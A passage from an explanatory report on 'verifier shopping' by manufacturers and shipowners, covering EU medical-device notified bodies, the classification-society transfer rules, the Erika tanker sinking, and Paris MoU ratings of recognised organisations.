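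The national government still decides whether to designate a body. If it wants to go ahead after hearing the objections and giving its reasons, the Commission must publish the designation. A lax government can therefore approve a weak certifier, but it has to defend the decision to all the other governments.

The process is slow. The main steps with fixed time limits add up to 239 days, or about eight months, not counting the preliminary report, the site visit and the time the applicant takes to correct its failures.

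After designation, the national authority must audit each body on site at least once a year, watch its auditors at work in factories, and review a sample of its assessments. A joint team must also repeat the full assessment. The 2017 text required this three years after designation and every fourth year after that, but the Commission later lengthened both intervals to five years. The authorities themselves undergo peer review every third year.

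The file reviews are a back-check in which the authority tests whether the notified body drew the right conclusions from the information the manufacturer supplied. They should catch careless or lenient judgements, but would probably miss a fraud like PIP's, in which the information was false. To catch such fraud, the Regulation relies on the notified bodies, which must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products. For class III devices, they must also, where appropriate, check that the quantities of materials match the number of finished devices.

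Some high-risk devices get another check. For a new class III implant such as Calder's knee, the notified body normally has to send its clinical assessment to the Commission, which passes it to a panel of independent experts. The panel may comment on the evidence or decide within 21 days not to. The notified body can ignore the advice, but the Commission must list such cases in an annual overview. This check makes shopping less useful, because Calder would face the same panel whichever notified body it chose.

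### The shortage of notified bodies

Every notified body needed a new designation to work under the Regulation. The Commission had counted 78 bodies in 2011. Only 36 held the new designation in January 2023, when the Commission proposed giving manufacturers more time, and about 50 held it by 2025. Brexit had also removed the British bodies from the list.

Meanwhile, notified bodies had much more work. Almost every device with an old certificate needed a new one, and the European Commission describes the clinical evidence requirements as stricter than before. Notified bodies also had to check some products that manufacturers used to certify themselves, such as reusable surgical instruments.

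A survey of notified bodies, cited in the Commission's January 2023 proposal, shows the size of the backlog. By October 2022 the bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new Regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. Nearly 23,000 certificates had been valid under the old directives, and about 17,000 of them were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. The bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. The comparison is rough, because some manufacturers had dropped products and new certificates don't always replace old ones one for one. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, reported that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, based on its own 2022 survey.

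The EU responded in March 2023 with Regulation 2023/607, which moved the deadline for replacing old certificates from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for class III devices and most class IIb implants, and to the end of 2028 for lower-risk devices. To get the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract with one by 26 September 2024, among other conditions.

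This was one of several extensions. The Commission said the extensions were meant to prevent product shortages and give notified bodies and manufacturers time to catch up, according to *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Medical devices*, blames notified bodies' limited capacity and says the extensions were not enough to solve the remaining problems. Gemmell (2026), head of regulatory affairs at InnoScot Health, a Scottish organisation that helps develop new medical products, writes in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification* that the delays and costs are affecting patients' access to devices.

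The disclosure rules accounted for very little of this cost. Declaring an earlier withdrawal takes a few lines on a form, and reporting one takes a database entry. Most of the cost came from redesignating every notified body, demanding better clinical evidence, and putting almost every existing device through the new process within a few years. Joint assessment is arguably an anti-shopping measure, since it removes the lenient bodies that shoppers look for. But the EU could have kept it and still avoided some of the backlog, for example by designating enough bodies before setting the manufacturers' deadline.

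### Did the rules reduce shopping?

Manufacturers probably shopped less after 2021, but the shortage of notified bodies alone could explain that. A company that left its notified body risked going to the back of another body's queue. From September 2024 it also needed a signed contract with a notified body to keep selling a device under an old certificate.

The shortage also meant that notified bodies lost less by being strict. A notified body with a long waiting list can replace a lost client almost immediately, so the value of keeping any one client (V in the first section's inequality) is close to zero.

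Scarcity may also have weakened supervision. If a national authority suspends one of 36 notified bodies, hundreds of manufacturers may be unable to find another, and hospitals may run short of devices. An authority that knows this could hesitate to act, and a notified body that expects it to hesitate has less to fear from being caught. This is a guess about incentives, but it is a reason not to treat a shortage of notified bodies as a solution to shopping.

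Some manufacturers continued to move between notified bodies, or at least the bodies expected them to. Team-NB's *MDR Application and appropriate surveillance Transfer agreement* (2025) is a model contract for moving a pending application from one notified body to another. It treats the new application as meeting the conditions for the extended deadline, so a manufacturer can move without losing the extra time. A manufacturer might move because its first body was too slow or too expensive, or because it had received a bad review.

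This uncertainty makes the disclosure rules less useful during a backlog. In an invented example, 100 manufacturers withdraw their applications, 80 because of delays and 20 after a bad review. A second body that sees only the withdrawal should put the chance of a bad review at 20%. If the backlog shrinks and only 10 withdraw because of delays, while 20 still withdraw after a bad review, the chance rises to 67%. The rules should therefore become more useful as waiting times fall, which is also when manufacturers will find it easier to shop.

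EUDAMED should eventually supply the data, missing under the old directives, to compare devices that switched certifying bodies with devices that didn't. Researchers could also compare device types that many bodies can certify with those that only a few can. If switching after a withdrawal stayed rare even where capacity was plentiful, scarcity would be a poor explanation and the rules would be a more likely one.

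The authorities should already have some of the information, because under the Regulation they are supposed to jointly monitor trends in transfers between notified bodies. Publishing the number of transfers, with the reasons for each, would be more useful than another general statement that the system has improved.

### The proposal to loosen the rules

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of the Regulation and of the parallel law on diagnostic tests. The changes would affect notified bodies in several ways:

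- They would have time limits for completing their assessments, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025).
- Certificates would no longer expire automatically after at most five years, as Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, explains.
- Some devices would move to lower risk classes, and "well-established technologies" would face lighter requirements, RAPS reports.

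Four days earlier, the Commission had published a separate draft regulation on how notified bodies work, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026). Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules* describes the draft as covering timelines, quotations and costs. Standard rules for quotations could make it easier for manufacturers to compare bodies on price and speed, which is a legitimate kind of shopping. But faster assessments would also make it easier for manufacturers to leave a body after a bad review, and bodies with shorter queues would have more reason to worry about losing clients.

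At present, a notified body must reassess a device before renewing its certificate, using the same methods as the first time. Ending the five-year limit on certificates would remove these renewals, leaving fewer chances to find an old mistake but also giving manufacturers fewer natural occasions to look for an easier certifier.

The revision is not yet law, because Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states' health ministers adopted their own position on 8 December 2026, according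 to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026).

Industry groups mostly like the direction of the reform. MedTech Europe broadly supports the changes for diagnostic tests and wants some of them to go further, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. In *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026), the trade association Pharma Deutschland welcomed many of the improvements in the parliamentary committee's draft.

The strongest criticism comes from TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies. In *Medizinprodukte*, it accuses the Commission of giving up the precautionary principle and objects that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits and reduce other controls. Its members, which include PIP's certifier TÜV Rheinland, sell these audits, so they have money at stake. The objection is still serious, because PIP's fraud depended heavily on visits being announced.

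A device waiting for certification can't help patients, but a patient with a faulty implant may need surgery to remove it. The right balance between speed and scrutiny probably differs between products. A lighter check may add little risk for a surgical instrument with decades of safe use, while extra review is most valuable for devices such as a new implant whose clinical evidence comes from another device.

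After the ministers' vote, the TÜV-Verband welcomed some progress but warned of safety gaps. It suggested fewer checks and lower costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, rather than lower requirements for everyone. Notified bodies would need good information to decide which manufacturers qualified. A trade group has asked the authorities to give notified bodies access to EUDAMED for such risk-based oversight, according to another edition of RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. A manufacturer's record would have to include its withdrawn applications as well as its certificates, because otherwise a company that had shopped successfully would look as though it had passed the first time.

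## Ships that change classification society to avoid repairs

A shipowner, like a device maker, chooses and pays the organisation that certifies its safety. A device maker must tell its new certifier that it withdrew an earlier application, but a shipowner who switches between the main classification societies must still complete any unfinished repairs by the original dates.

This rule blocks the simplest form of verifier shopping, in which an owner changes society to escape a repair order, but it can't ensure that the new society inspects the ship properly. The tanker Erika changed society in 1998, when an early version of the rule was already in force, and broke up off Brittany less than 18 months later.

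### What a classification society does

A classification society publishes technical rules for ships, approves designs against them, and sends surveyors to check that each ship still complies. A ship that complies is "in class". Its society surveys it every year. The most demanding survey, called the special survey, takes place every five years and concentrates on the structure. On an old tanker this means measuring the thickness of the steel at thousands of points, because corrosion thins the steel inside tanks that people rarely enter.

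Shipowners need their ships classed to do business. Insurers normally insist on it, and oil companies may consider a ship's society when deciding whether to charter the ship. More than 50 organisations offer classification of some kind, but members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) class over 90% of the tonnage in international trade.

Most large societies also certify ships for governments. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) defines a class certificate as one confirming that a ship is fit for a particular use under the society's own published rules. It defines a statutory certificate as one issued by or for the flag state (the country where the ship is registered), showing that the ship complies with international conventions. A society that certifies ships for a state is called a recognised organisation.

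Shipowners usually pay for both classification and safety certification. The *Erika* flew Malta's flag, and Malta had delegated its safety certificates to whichever society classed the ship, according to the *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* by CPEM, France's permanent commission of inquiry into accidents at sea. Even when Malta had the ship inspected separately in May 1999, the owners paid the company that did the inspection. CPEM thought that flag states that delegate certification seem to do little more than check the society's surveyors very occasionally.

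A society that loses a ship over a strict survey probably loses two sources of income, and the flag state, which is supposed to be its other client, may hardly notice.

### How an owner could leave a repair behind

When a surveyor finds a fault that doesn't need immediate repair, the society issues a "condition of class". IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) defines this as a requirement to carry out repairs, surveys or other measures within a set time to keep class. The society can suspend or withdraw the ship's class if a condition is overdue or the owner misses a periodic survey.

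Suppose that in January society A tells the owner of a 17-year-old tanker to replace 80 tonnes of corroded deck steel by 1 June. The work will cost $1.2 million, and the owner will lose another $300,000 in income while the ship is in the yard. In May the owner applies to society B instead of making the repairs. (These figures are invented.)

If the societies don't share information, B knows only what the owner tells it and what its own surveyor can see. The surveyor may see very little, since nobody can safely climb into a tank while the ship is loading. If B accepts the ship, the owner can ignore A's repair order, because the only penalty for doing so was losing A's class. The owner saves $1.5 million, less the cost of the move.

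Owners are more tempted to switch societies as a ship ages. An owner who plans to scrap a tanker in two years may never earn back the price of the new steel. The new society gains a client without having to issue a false report. It only has to inspect the ship less closely than the old one did, which can easily happen by accident.

### What the transfer rules require

IACS members had a transfer of class agreement by 1998. Its successor is a procedure known as PR1A, which covers most ships of more than 100 gross tons. It applies when both societies are subject to IACS's scheme for checking their quality systems. The invented tanker would go through these steps:

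1. The owner asks B in writing to take the ship and authorises it to obtain the ship's record. B notifies A within two working days.
2. A has two working days to send B a list of all overdue surveys and all conditions of class, with their dates. It must also warn B of any recent survey that might add to the list.
3. Someone has to clear everything that is overdue. For a ship under 15 years old B can do this, but for an older ship it has to be A.
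4. B carries out its own entry survey, even if A's records are up to date.
5. B gives the flag state three working days to issue instructions. It can then grant an interim certificate, which lets the ship trade. The remaining conditions and their dates must appear with the certificate or in the survey record on board.
6. A makes its full survey records available within a month of the request, including the thickness measurements from the last special survey. B reviews them and collects the ship's plans before it issues a full certificate.
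7. Within a month of final entry, B sends A a list of what it has done, or will do, about each condition.

The special treatment of older ships in step 3 is the strongest protection against shopping, because the society that ordered the repair decides whether the owner has done it. The owner cannot have a more lenient society make that decision.

However, this applies only to overdue items, and in May the tanker's repair isn't due for another few weeks. The repair order and its deadline pass to society B, whose surveyor will judge whether the new steel is good enough. An owner therefore has more to gain by leaving before the deadline than after it, much as a device maker does better to withdraw than to wait for a refusal. Society A can object if it has clear grounds to believe B is not meeting its obligations, but it no longer controls the certificate.

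The entry survey also becomes more demanding with age.

| Age of ship | Minimum hull survey on entry |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Annual survey |
| 5 to 10 years | Annual survey and a sample of ballast spaces |
| 10 to 20 years | Annual survey and a sample of ballast and cargo spaces, with some exceptions |
| 15 to 20 years, most tankers and bulk carriers | Intermediate or special survey, whichever is due next |
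| 20 years and over | Special survey |

An owner can't use a move to avoid a special survey on a ship of 20 or more, because the move itself requires one.

Other parts of the procedure are looser. If A doesn't reply within three working days, B may rely on a record supplied by the owner, but anything overdue that turns up later must be dealt with at the next port. B can accept A's thickness measurements if they are recent enough and its own spot checks confirm them. It can also issue a full certificate without some of the plans if it tried in good faith to get them and recorded its reasons.

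The European Commission raised concerns about passenger ships that lacked essential documents, such as fire control plans, after changing class, according to IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025). IACS then added these documents to the plans that owners of passenger ships must submit. Another recent change lets surveyors examine some oil tankers' cargo tanks from outside if the tanks have no internal structure. The latest revision has applied since January 2026. None of these amendments changed the rules on unfinished repairs.

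EU law backs up the private agreement. Article 10 of the European Parliament and Council's 2009 Regulation bars a recognised organisation from issuing statutory certificates to a ship that is changing class for safety reasons until the flag state has had a chance to say whether a full inspection is needed. PR1A's three-day wait puts this into practice. Recognised organisations must also publish class information on their websites, but this excludes conditions still within their deadlines, so the public can learn about a required repair only once it is late.

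PR1A gives a ship's new classification society much more information than the EU's device rules give a second verifier. The new society gets the previous surveyor's measurements and a list of faults to correct. It doesn't need to know why the owner left the previous society, because the repairs are due whatever the reason.

Classification societies still compete for these transfers. The Croatian Register of Shipping, an IACS member, tells owners that moving a ship to its class is "a simple and inexpensive process", and its brochure also says that it will accept other members' surveys towards the entry survey. The offer may be harmless, since a ship with good records from a competent society needs less work, but it would also attract an owner with something to hide. A notified body that advertised easier assessments would be breaking EU law.

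### Ships that leave the association

PR1A binds only societies within IACS's quality scheme. If the tanker's owner switches to a society outside the scheme, the new society has no duty under the procedure to ask for A's records or enforce A's repair orders. The owner can then avoid the repair, as in the example without shared rules.

After a switch, insurers and charterers may not accept the new class, and port inspectors may select the ship for inspection more often. An owner who carries valuable cargo for large oil companies would probably lose more than the repairs would have cost. The switch might still save money for a ship near the end of its life, in a trade where customers ask few questions.

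A ship can't escape its old conditions by briefly joining a society outside the scheme, because PR1A's obligations continue for six months after a society withdraws class, whatever class the ship holds in the meantime. If a tanker left society A for an outside society in May and applied to society B in August, its old conditions would still apply. IACS has a separate entry procedure, PR1D, for ships that arrive from outside the scheme and aren't covered by PR1A, according to CRS's *Transfer of class requirements*.

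Since July 2019, PR1D has also covered some ships that were already in the scheme. A society that joins IACS may bring in ships that don't meet the association's standards. When one of these ships moves to another member, the society it is leaving must disclose that the ship does not comply, according to IACS's revision history. Without this disclosure, an owner could use a new member to get a non-compliant ship into the association and then move it to another member without revealing the problem.

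### The Erika

The Erika was a 24-year-old tanker carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil from Dunkirk to Italy. On 11 December 1999, in a storm in the Bay of Biscay, it began to list because oil was leaking from a cargo tank into an adjacent ballast tank. The crew found cracks in the deck up to 2.4 metres long. Early the next morning part of the ship's side tore away, and about two hours later the hull broke in two. Rescuers saved the whole crew, but the oil polluted several hundred kilometres of coast.

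The ship had sailed under eight names and three flags. Four classification societies had classed it, all IACS members: NK of Japan from 1975, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) from 1980, Bureau Veritas of France from 1993, and RINA of Italy from June 1998.

The ship's weak point was its pair of No. 2 ballast tanks, which had once held cargo. They had lost nearly all their protective coating and contained seawater next to tanks of heated oil. CPEM reconstructed what the ship's last two classification societies knew about the tanks.

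| Date | Society | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Bureau Veritas | Surveyors judged the No. 2 tanks unacceptable. Steel there had lost up to 19% of its thickness, and some of the frames needed replacing. |
| February 1998 | RINA | A surveyor inspected the ship before a possible transfer and found cracked frames in the tanks. The main deck had holes, and its plating had lost 18% to 68% of its thickness. |
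| June 1998 | Bureau Veritas, then RINA | Bureau Veritas extended the ship's class for a few days so that it could reach a repair yard in Montenegro. RINA then took over. |
| June to August 1998 | RINA | RINA carried out a special survey, and the yard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel. |
| August 1999 | RINA | The first part of the annual survey covered the engine but not the ballast tanks. |
| November 1999 | RINA | The second part found thinning steel in the No. 2 tanks. RINA told the owners to have it measured before January 2000. |

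The Erika's owners changed classification society just as the ship's five-yearly special survey fell due, a year after Bureau Veritas had recorded serious corrosion. After the sinking, Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* complained that it was too easy to "class-hop" and noted that four societies had classed the ship.

But the details don't fit a simple case of shopping. RINA knew about the ship's condition. After the visit in February 1998, its surveyor concluded that RINA should not accept the ship without very extensive work, according to the French text of the inquiry on Vie publique, a government website. The final decision belonged to RINA's head office. In March, the ship's manager dropped a plan to change class. When the transfer did go ahead, RINA carried out a special survey, which Bureau Veritas would also have had to do.

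The owners may still have expected RINA to demand less new steel than Bureau Veritas. To test this, an investigator would need to know what repairs Bureau Veritas would have ordered in the summer of 1998. The ship's use of four societies is weaker evidence that its owners sought leniency, because it stayed with ABS for 13 years and with NK and Bureau Veritas for about five each. Owners moving between lenient societies would normally switch sooner.

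A more complete exchange of records would probably not have saved the Erika either. The transfer agreement already obliged RINA to take on all of Bureau Veritas's repair requirements, and RINA had seen the corrosion for itself, but it did too little about it.

CPEM criticised the special survey for measuring too few points (about 7,000) for a ship of that size. The steel in some upper parts of the No. 2 tanks had already lost about a quarter of its thickness. In another ballast tank, the yard had fitted a new deck plate 12 millimetres thick where the original was 16, and RINA recorded the thinner plate in its own report.

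In RINA's favour, the repaired hull exceeded the IACS minimum for overall strength, by 5.5% at the deck amidships and 3.4% at the deck near the No. 2 tanks. These are thin margins for a rusting ship with years of service ahead, and corrosion progressed quickly after the repairs. A piece of internal framing recovered from the seabed, probably from one of the No. 2 tanks, had lost 28% of its thickness on average and up to half in places.

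The survey of November 1999 was the last real chance to stop the ship. RINA found that the steel had thinned but didn't measure it, and gave the owners until January to have that done. CPEM found this all the more worrying because such measurements go beyond an ordinary annual survey. A contractor is thought to have visited the ship at Cartagena but put off the work because some equipment was missing. Nobody came at the next two ports. The ship left Dunkirk on 8 December still in class, because the January deadline hadn't passed.

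No transfer rule can correct leniency in setting deadlines. PR1A keeps a deadline in force when a ship changes society, but the surveyor chooses the deadline. An owner who can persuade the current society to wait two months doesn't need to switch to another.

Other inspectors didn't make up for the weak surveys. Port authorities inspected the Erika at least once a year and oil companies checked it several times in its final year, but none of them examined the internal structure. The ship was usually handling cargo during these inspections. On 23 November 1999, 17 months after the change of class, an inspector for Exxon found that several plans required for the transfer were still missing.

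Information from similar ships might have helped more than another review of the Erika's own file. The same yard had built seven sister ships, most of which developed structural problems. The deck of one fractured in 1992, and another needed 185 tonnes of new steel in 1995. IACS members classed all eight ships, but CPEM found that the societies had not exchanged information about them. A transfer agreement covers only one ship's history, so it would not alert a society to a weakness in the design.

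### Can victims hold the society liable?

CPEM's task was to prevent another accident, and it expressly avoided assigning blame. But it concluded that the ship would not have broken up if it had been as seaworthy as the societies had claimed 20 days earlier, according to Marine Link's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000). Experts appointed by the French courts similarly called the loss the inevitable consequence of serious corrosion in the No. 2 tanks, as the insurer ITIC reports in *ERIKA*.

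RINA replied that it had substantially complied with the applicable rules, and that a crack might have started during repair work. In a statement carried by Marine Link, it also said that maintenance was solely the responsibility of the owners or managers. The owner does have the first duty to maintain a ship, but insurers and flag states rely on class to find out which owners are neglecting theirs. Class would be worth very little to them if the owner's duty relieved the classification society of responsibility.

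A French court held RINA responsible in 2008, along with the ship's owner and manager. It also fined Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship, €375,000 and ordered €192 million in damages to the French state and other parties, according to Maritime Cyprus, a shipping blog. RINA had argued that it shared Malta's state immunity because it had issued certificates on Malta's behalf. The French courts convicted it anyway, and the Cour de cassation upheld the convictions in 2012, almost 13 years after the sinking.

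The immunity argument shows how a classification society can benefit from its double role. It can collect the owner's fee as a private business, then claim a government's protection when something goes wrong. If courts accepted this argument, a society would have the least to fear from lawsuits over its work for the public.

The Prestige case shows how much the outcome depends on the court. The tanker, classed by ABS, broke up off Spain in November 2002 and polluted the Spanish and French coasts. A French National Assembly inquiry called it "the return of the inadmissible", three years after the Erika. Spain sued ABS in New York and lost. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that Spain had not produced enough evidence that ABS had acted recklessly.

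Recklessness is much harder to prove than carelessness. A classification society that does a hurried survey and misses a fault may be careless without being reckless, and most lenient surveys probably look like this from outside. Where courts require proof of recklessness, the threat of a lawsuit will deter the worst conduct but little ordinary corner-cutting.

### Do ships in poor condition change society more often?

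A single accident like the Erika's can't show how common shopping is. In *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (2011), the economists Cariou and Wolff looked for a general pattern in port inspections of 7,500 vessels over six years. Port authorities consider a ship's flag and classification society when they choose which ships to inspect, so an owner might change either to make an inspection less likely.

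The study used a bivariate probit model. A probit model estimates how a ship's characteristics affect the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as changing society. The bivariate version models two events together, here a change of flag and a change of society, and allows for hidden causes they share. This matters because a single event, such as the sale of the ship, can lead to both.

Cariou and Wolff found that vessels in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and society, as were ships that had changed before. We would expect this if owners were avoiding scrutiny, and it is better evidence than any single scandal because it covers thousands of ships that never sank.

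A run-down ship's change of classification society isn't proof of shopping. Such ships are often cheap, and a buyer may prefer to work with its usual society. A strict society may also have forced a neglected ship out by withdrawing its class, in which case the change would be a sign that supervision was working.

Owners might also switch societies for two opposite reasons. An owner who wants an easy survey would look for a lax society, while one who wants fewer port inspections would look for a society with a good record, because ports are more likely to inspect ships whose society has a poor record. The second owner could end up with a stricter verifier than before. Either motive could explain a higher rate of switching among bad ships, so it is important to know which societies the ships moved to.

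A ship's choice of society does seem to help predict whether it will be detained. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, studied 26,515 inspections in the Indian Ocean region between 2002 and 2006. They found that a ship's age contributed 40% to the explanation of which ships were detained, its recognised organisation 31%, and the place of inspection 17%. The 31% could mean that some societies do worse work, or that owners of bad ships gather at certain societies. Shopping would produce both effects, since those owners would seek out lax societies.

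Suspected cases still appear. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, cited the Transatlantic, a small vessel built in 1997, as an example of "class jumping", or changing societies in the hope of more lenient treatment. As with the Erika, the timing of a move can raise suspicion but doesn't prove what the owner intended.

IACS may already have the data to show whether ships change society to avoid repairs. Once a society has withdrawn a ship's class, IACS requires it to report the ship's status, including overdue surveys and conditions, to the new society and a central transfer database. Researchers could use these reports to compare ships that moved with ships that stayed, as with medical devices, and to check whether the new society accepted cheaper repairs than the old one had specified.

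## How maritime authorities police the classification societies

When port inspectors board a foreign ship, they also check the work of the classification society that certified it. If they find a serious defect that the society's surveyors should have caught, they count it against the society. European port authorities publish the results and use them to choose which ships to inspect, so an owner who hires a weak society can expect more inspections. The European Commission can also fine a society or stop it from certifying ships for EU countries.

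These checks expose the worst of the societies that class ships calling at European ports. They have much less effect on the old tankers that carry sanctioned oil. Leading societies have dropped hundreds of ships over sanctions, but many such tankers have kept trading.

### How a detention counts against a society

In Europe and Canada, 27 maritime authorities coordinate their port state control under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), they carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025. They found defects during 9,879 of these inspections and detained the ship in 688, or 4.18%. The authorities can ban ships that they have detained repeatedly, and they issued 19 bans that year.

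When a ship is detained, the inspector decides whether the society is responsible. The crew may have broken a fire door since the last survey, but heavy corrosion has probably been there for years. The 2025 figures for individual societies add up to about 100 detentions for which inspectors held the society responsible, roughly 15% of the total.

A society's record over three years affects the risk profile of every ship it certifies, and therefore how often inspectors visit. A lenient society may save an owner money on repairs, but its clients lose time in port if its record is bad. This partly offsets the commercial advantage of being lenient.

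### Working through the performance list

The Paris MoU rates societies as high, medium, low or very low. The method, set out in Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026), allows for luck, since even a good society will occasionally certify a ship that inspectors detain. A society's rating falls to low if the number of detentions blamed on it exceeds

u = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

where N is the number of inspections over three years, p is the acceptable detention rate (2% for societies), and z is 1.645, which corresponds to 95% confidence.

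The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 273 inspections and 11 detentions in Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026).

- At the acceptable rate, it would have about 273 × 0.02 = 5.46 detentions.
- The allowance for luck is 1.645 × √(5.46 × 0.98), or about 3.81.
- The limit is therefore 5.46 + 0.5 + 3.81 = 9.77, which the table rounds to 10.

Eleven detentions exceed the limit, so the society gets a low rating. To get a high rating, a society has to stay below a second limit, calculated with the same formula but with minus signs. For the Bulgarian Register, the second limit is about 1 detention.

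The table also gives each society an "excess factor", which measures how far it is from the standard. Raising p from 2% to 3% lifts the Bulgarian Register's limit from 9.77 to 13.33. Its 11 detentions lie about 35% of the way between those limits, which gives an excess factor of 1.35.

| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions blamed on it | Rate | Limit for a low rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
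| DNV (Norway) | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | 399 | High |
| RINA (Italy) | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | 157 | High |
| NK (Japan) | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | 200 | High |
| Russian Maritime Register | 146 | 0 | 0% | 6 | High |
| Bulgarian Register | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | 10 | Low |
| "Other" | 342 | 35 | 10.2% | 12 | Low |

The list identifies very weak societies, but it hardly distinguishes between the large ones. The acceptable rate of 2% is about five times the 0.41% average for the societies on the list. RINA could have had six times as many detentions without getting a low rating. NK's rate is more than three times DNV's, yet both have the top rating.

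Small societies have the opposite problem, because their ratings depend heavily on chance. Intermaritime Certification Services has a high rating after 78 inspections and no detentions. A society with a true detention rate of 2% would have about a one in five chance of the same record. Societies with fewer than 60 inspections over three years don't get their own rating.

The authorities plan to fix some of this on 6 July 2027, when they will start comparing each society with the actual average. A society will get a low rating if its detention rate is at least twice the average, according to Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*. Applied to the 2023–2025 figures, that rule alone would give low ratings to 18 named societies instead of two. The new method also allows for small samples, so the real number will probably be smaller. It will cover every society, however few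 inspections the society has had.

Inspectors will link each serious defect to the relevant certificate, and the defect will count against whichever society issued or endorsed it. They will no longer judge whether the society was to blame. This will make the results more consistent and leave societies less room to argue. It will also penalise some societies for damage that happened after a good survey, though that should matter less when every society is compared with the average.

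### What port inspectors miss

The list counts only the defects that inspectors find. Fire doors are among the most common problems, and an inspector can check one in a few minutes. Corrosion inside a ballast tank is much harder to find, as it was on the Erika. A society that surveys hull structure carelessly could keep a good rating for a long time if it checks visible equipment well.

A lenient survey hurts a society's rating only if inspectors board the ship, find the fault and blame the society for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances of these steps in a given year are 60%, 30% and 50%, each given the one before. The chance of all three is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9%. That is slightly below the 10% chance of detection at which honesty became more profitable for the verifier in the first section, and the usual penalty here is one more detention in a three-year total.

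### The European Commission's powers

The EU supervises societies directly as well as through their ships. Under the European Parliament and Council's 2009 Regulation, a society needs EU recognition before it can certify ships on behalf of a member state. A member state requests recognition, and the Commission and that state assess the society together.

The Commission must refuse to recognize a society that fails the minimum criteria or whose record poses an unacceptable threat to safety or the environment. It can also limit recognition to certain types or sizes of ship. The criteria give some protection against capture, because they bar shipowners and shipbuilders from controlling a society and bar the society from depending substantially on one company for its income.

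The Commission must reassess every recognised society at least once every two years. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) carries out inspections on its behalf. Its inspectors can visit a society's regional offices and randomly check ships, both in service and under construction. Societies must write this access into their contracts with shipowners, so that a client can't use confidentiality to keep the inspectors out.

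If a society performs badly, the Commission has three main powers:

1. It can order the society to fix the problem by a deadline.
2. It can fine the society for serious or repeated failures, or for misleading the Commission, and impose further penalties until it complies. The total may not exceed 5% of the society's average turnover from the relevant work over the previous three years.
3. It must withdraw recognition if repeated and serious failures create an unacceptable threat. It must also do so if the society obstructs assessments, doesn't pay its fines, or tries to get someone else to cover them.

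The ban on passing on fines matters because a society insured against them would have less reason to fear them. Fines also give the European Commission an option between issuing a warning and withdrawing recognition. In its rules on penalties, the Commission calls for a "more nuanced, flexible and graduated response" than withdrawal alone. Withdrawing recognition from a large society, like suspending a notified body, could disrupt so many clients that the Commission might hesitate to do it.

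Member states can separately suspend or withdraw their own authorisation of a society under an accompanying directive. They must give reasons and tell the other member states.

The Regulation also required the recognised societies to set up an independent body to check and certify their quality-management systems. The societies maintain this body themselves, which looks like the usual conflict of interest, but they all share it, so none can switch to an easier one. A bigger limitation is that a quality system mostly concerns procedures, and a surveyor can follow every procedure and still give an owner too long to replace thin steel.

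The text of the law doesn't show how readily the Commission uses these powers. In 2022 the Russian Maritime Register, a major society, lost its membership of IACS, the industry association of leading societies. IACS made the decision after taking legal advice about British sanctions, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site. The decision had nothing to do with the quality of the Register's surveys. Its record in European ports was good, with one detention in 476 inspections in the 2022–2024 list from the Paris MoU (2025).

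EU recognition also matters only to member states. Other countries can let a society the EU has never assessed certify the ships that fly their flags. Ships under some of these flags are often detained. Between 2023 and 2025, 44 of 138 inspections of ships under Cameroon's flag led to detention, as did 59 of 205 under Tanzania's. These figures include detentions for which the society wasn't to blame, but a flag state that tolerates ships in poor condition is unlikely to be strict about who surveys them.

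### Have the societies improved?

The worst ratings have become rarer. The list for 2019 had three societies in its lowest category (Paris MoU, 2020). Maritime Cyprus reports none in that category for the next two years, and the latest list has none either.

The detention figures are less encouraging. Inspectors blamed societies for 80 detentions in 2019, or about 4.5 per 1,000 inspections. That rate was about 4.2 in 2021 and about 6 in 2025, though the 2025 figure is approximate because a ship may hold certificates from more than one society. The overall detention rate also fell, from 3.9% in 2017 to 2.9% in 2020, and then rose to 4.2%.

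The detention record of the minor societies grouped as "Other" got much worse, going from 14 detentions in 320 inspections in the Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2019-2021* (2023) to 35 in 342 in the latest table.

The 2025 annual report describes "a measurable decline in the quality of certain ROs" (recognised organisations). Yet a summary of the results in *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*, published by the marine surveyors' institute IIMS, reports "no concerning trends". Both statements can be true, because the rating bands are so wide that a society can get noticeably worse without changing category.

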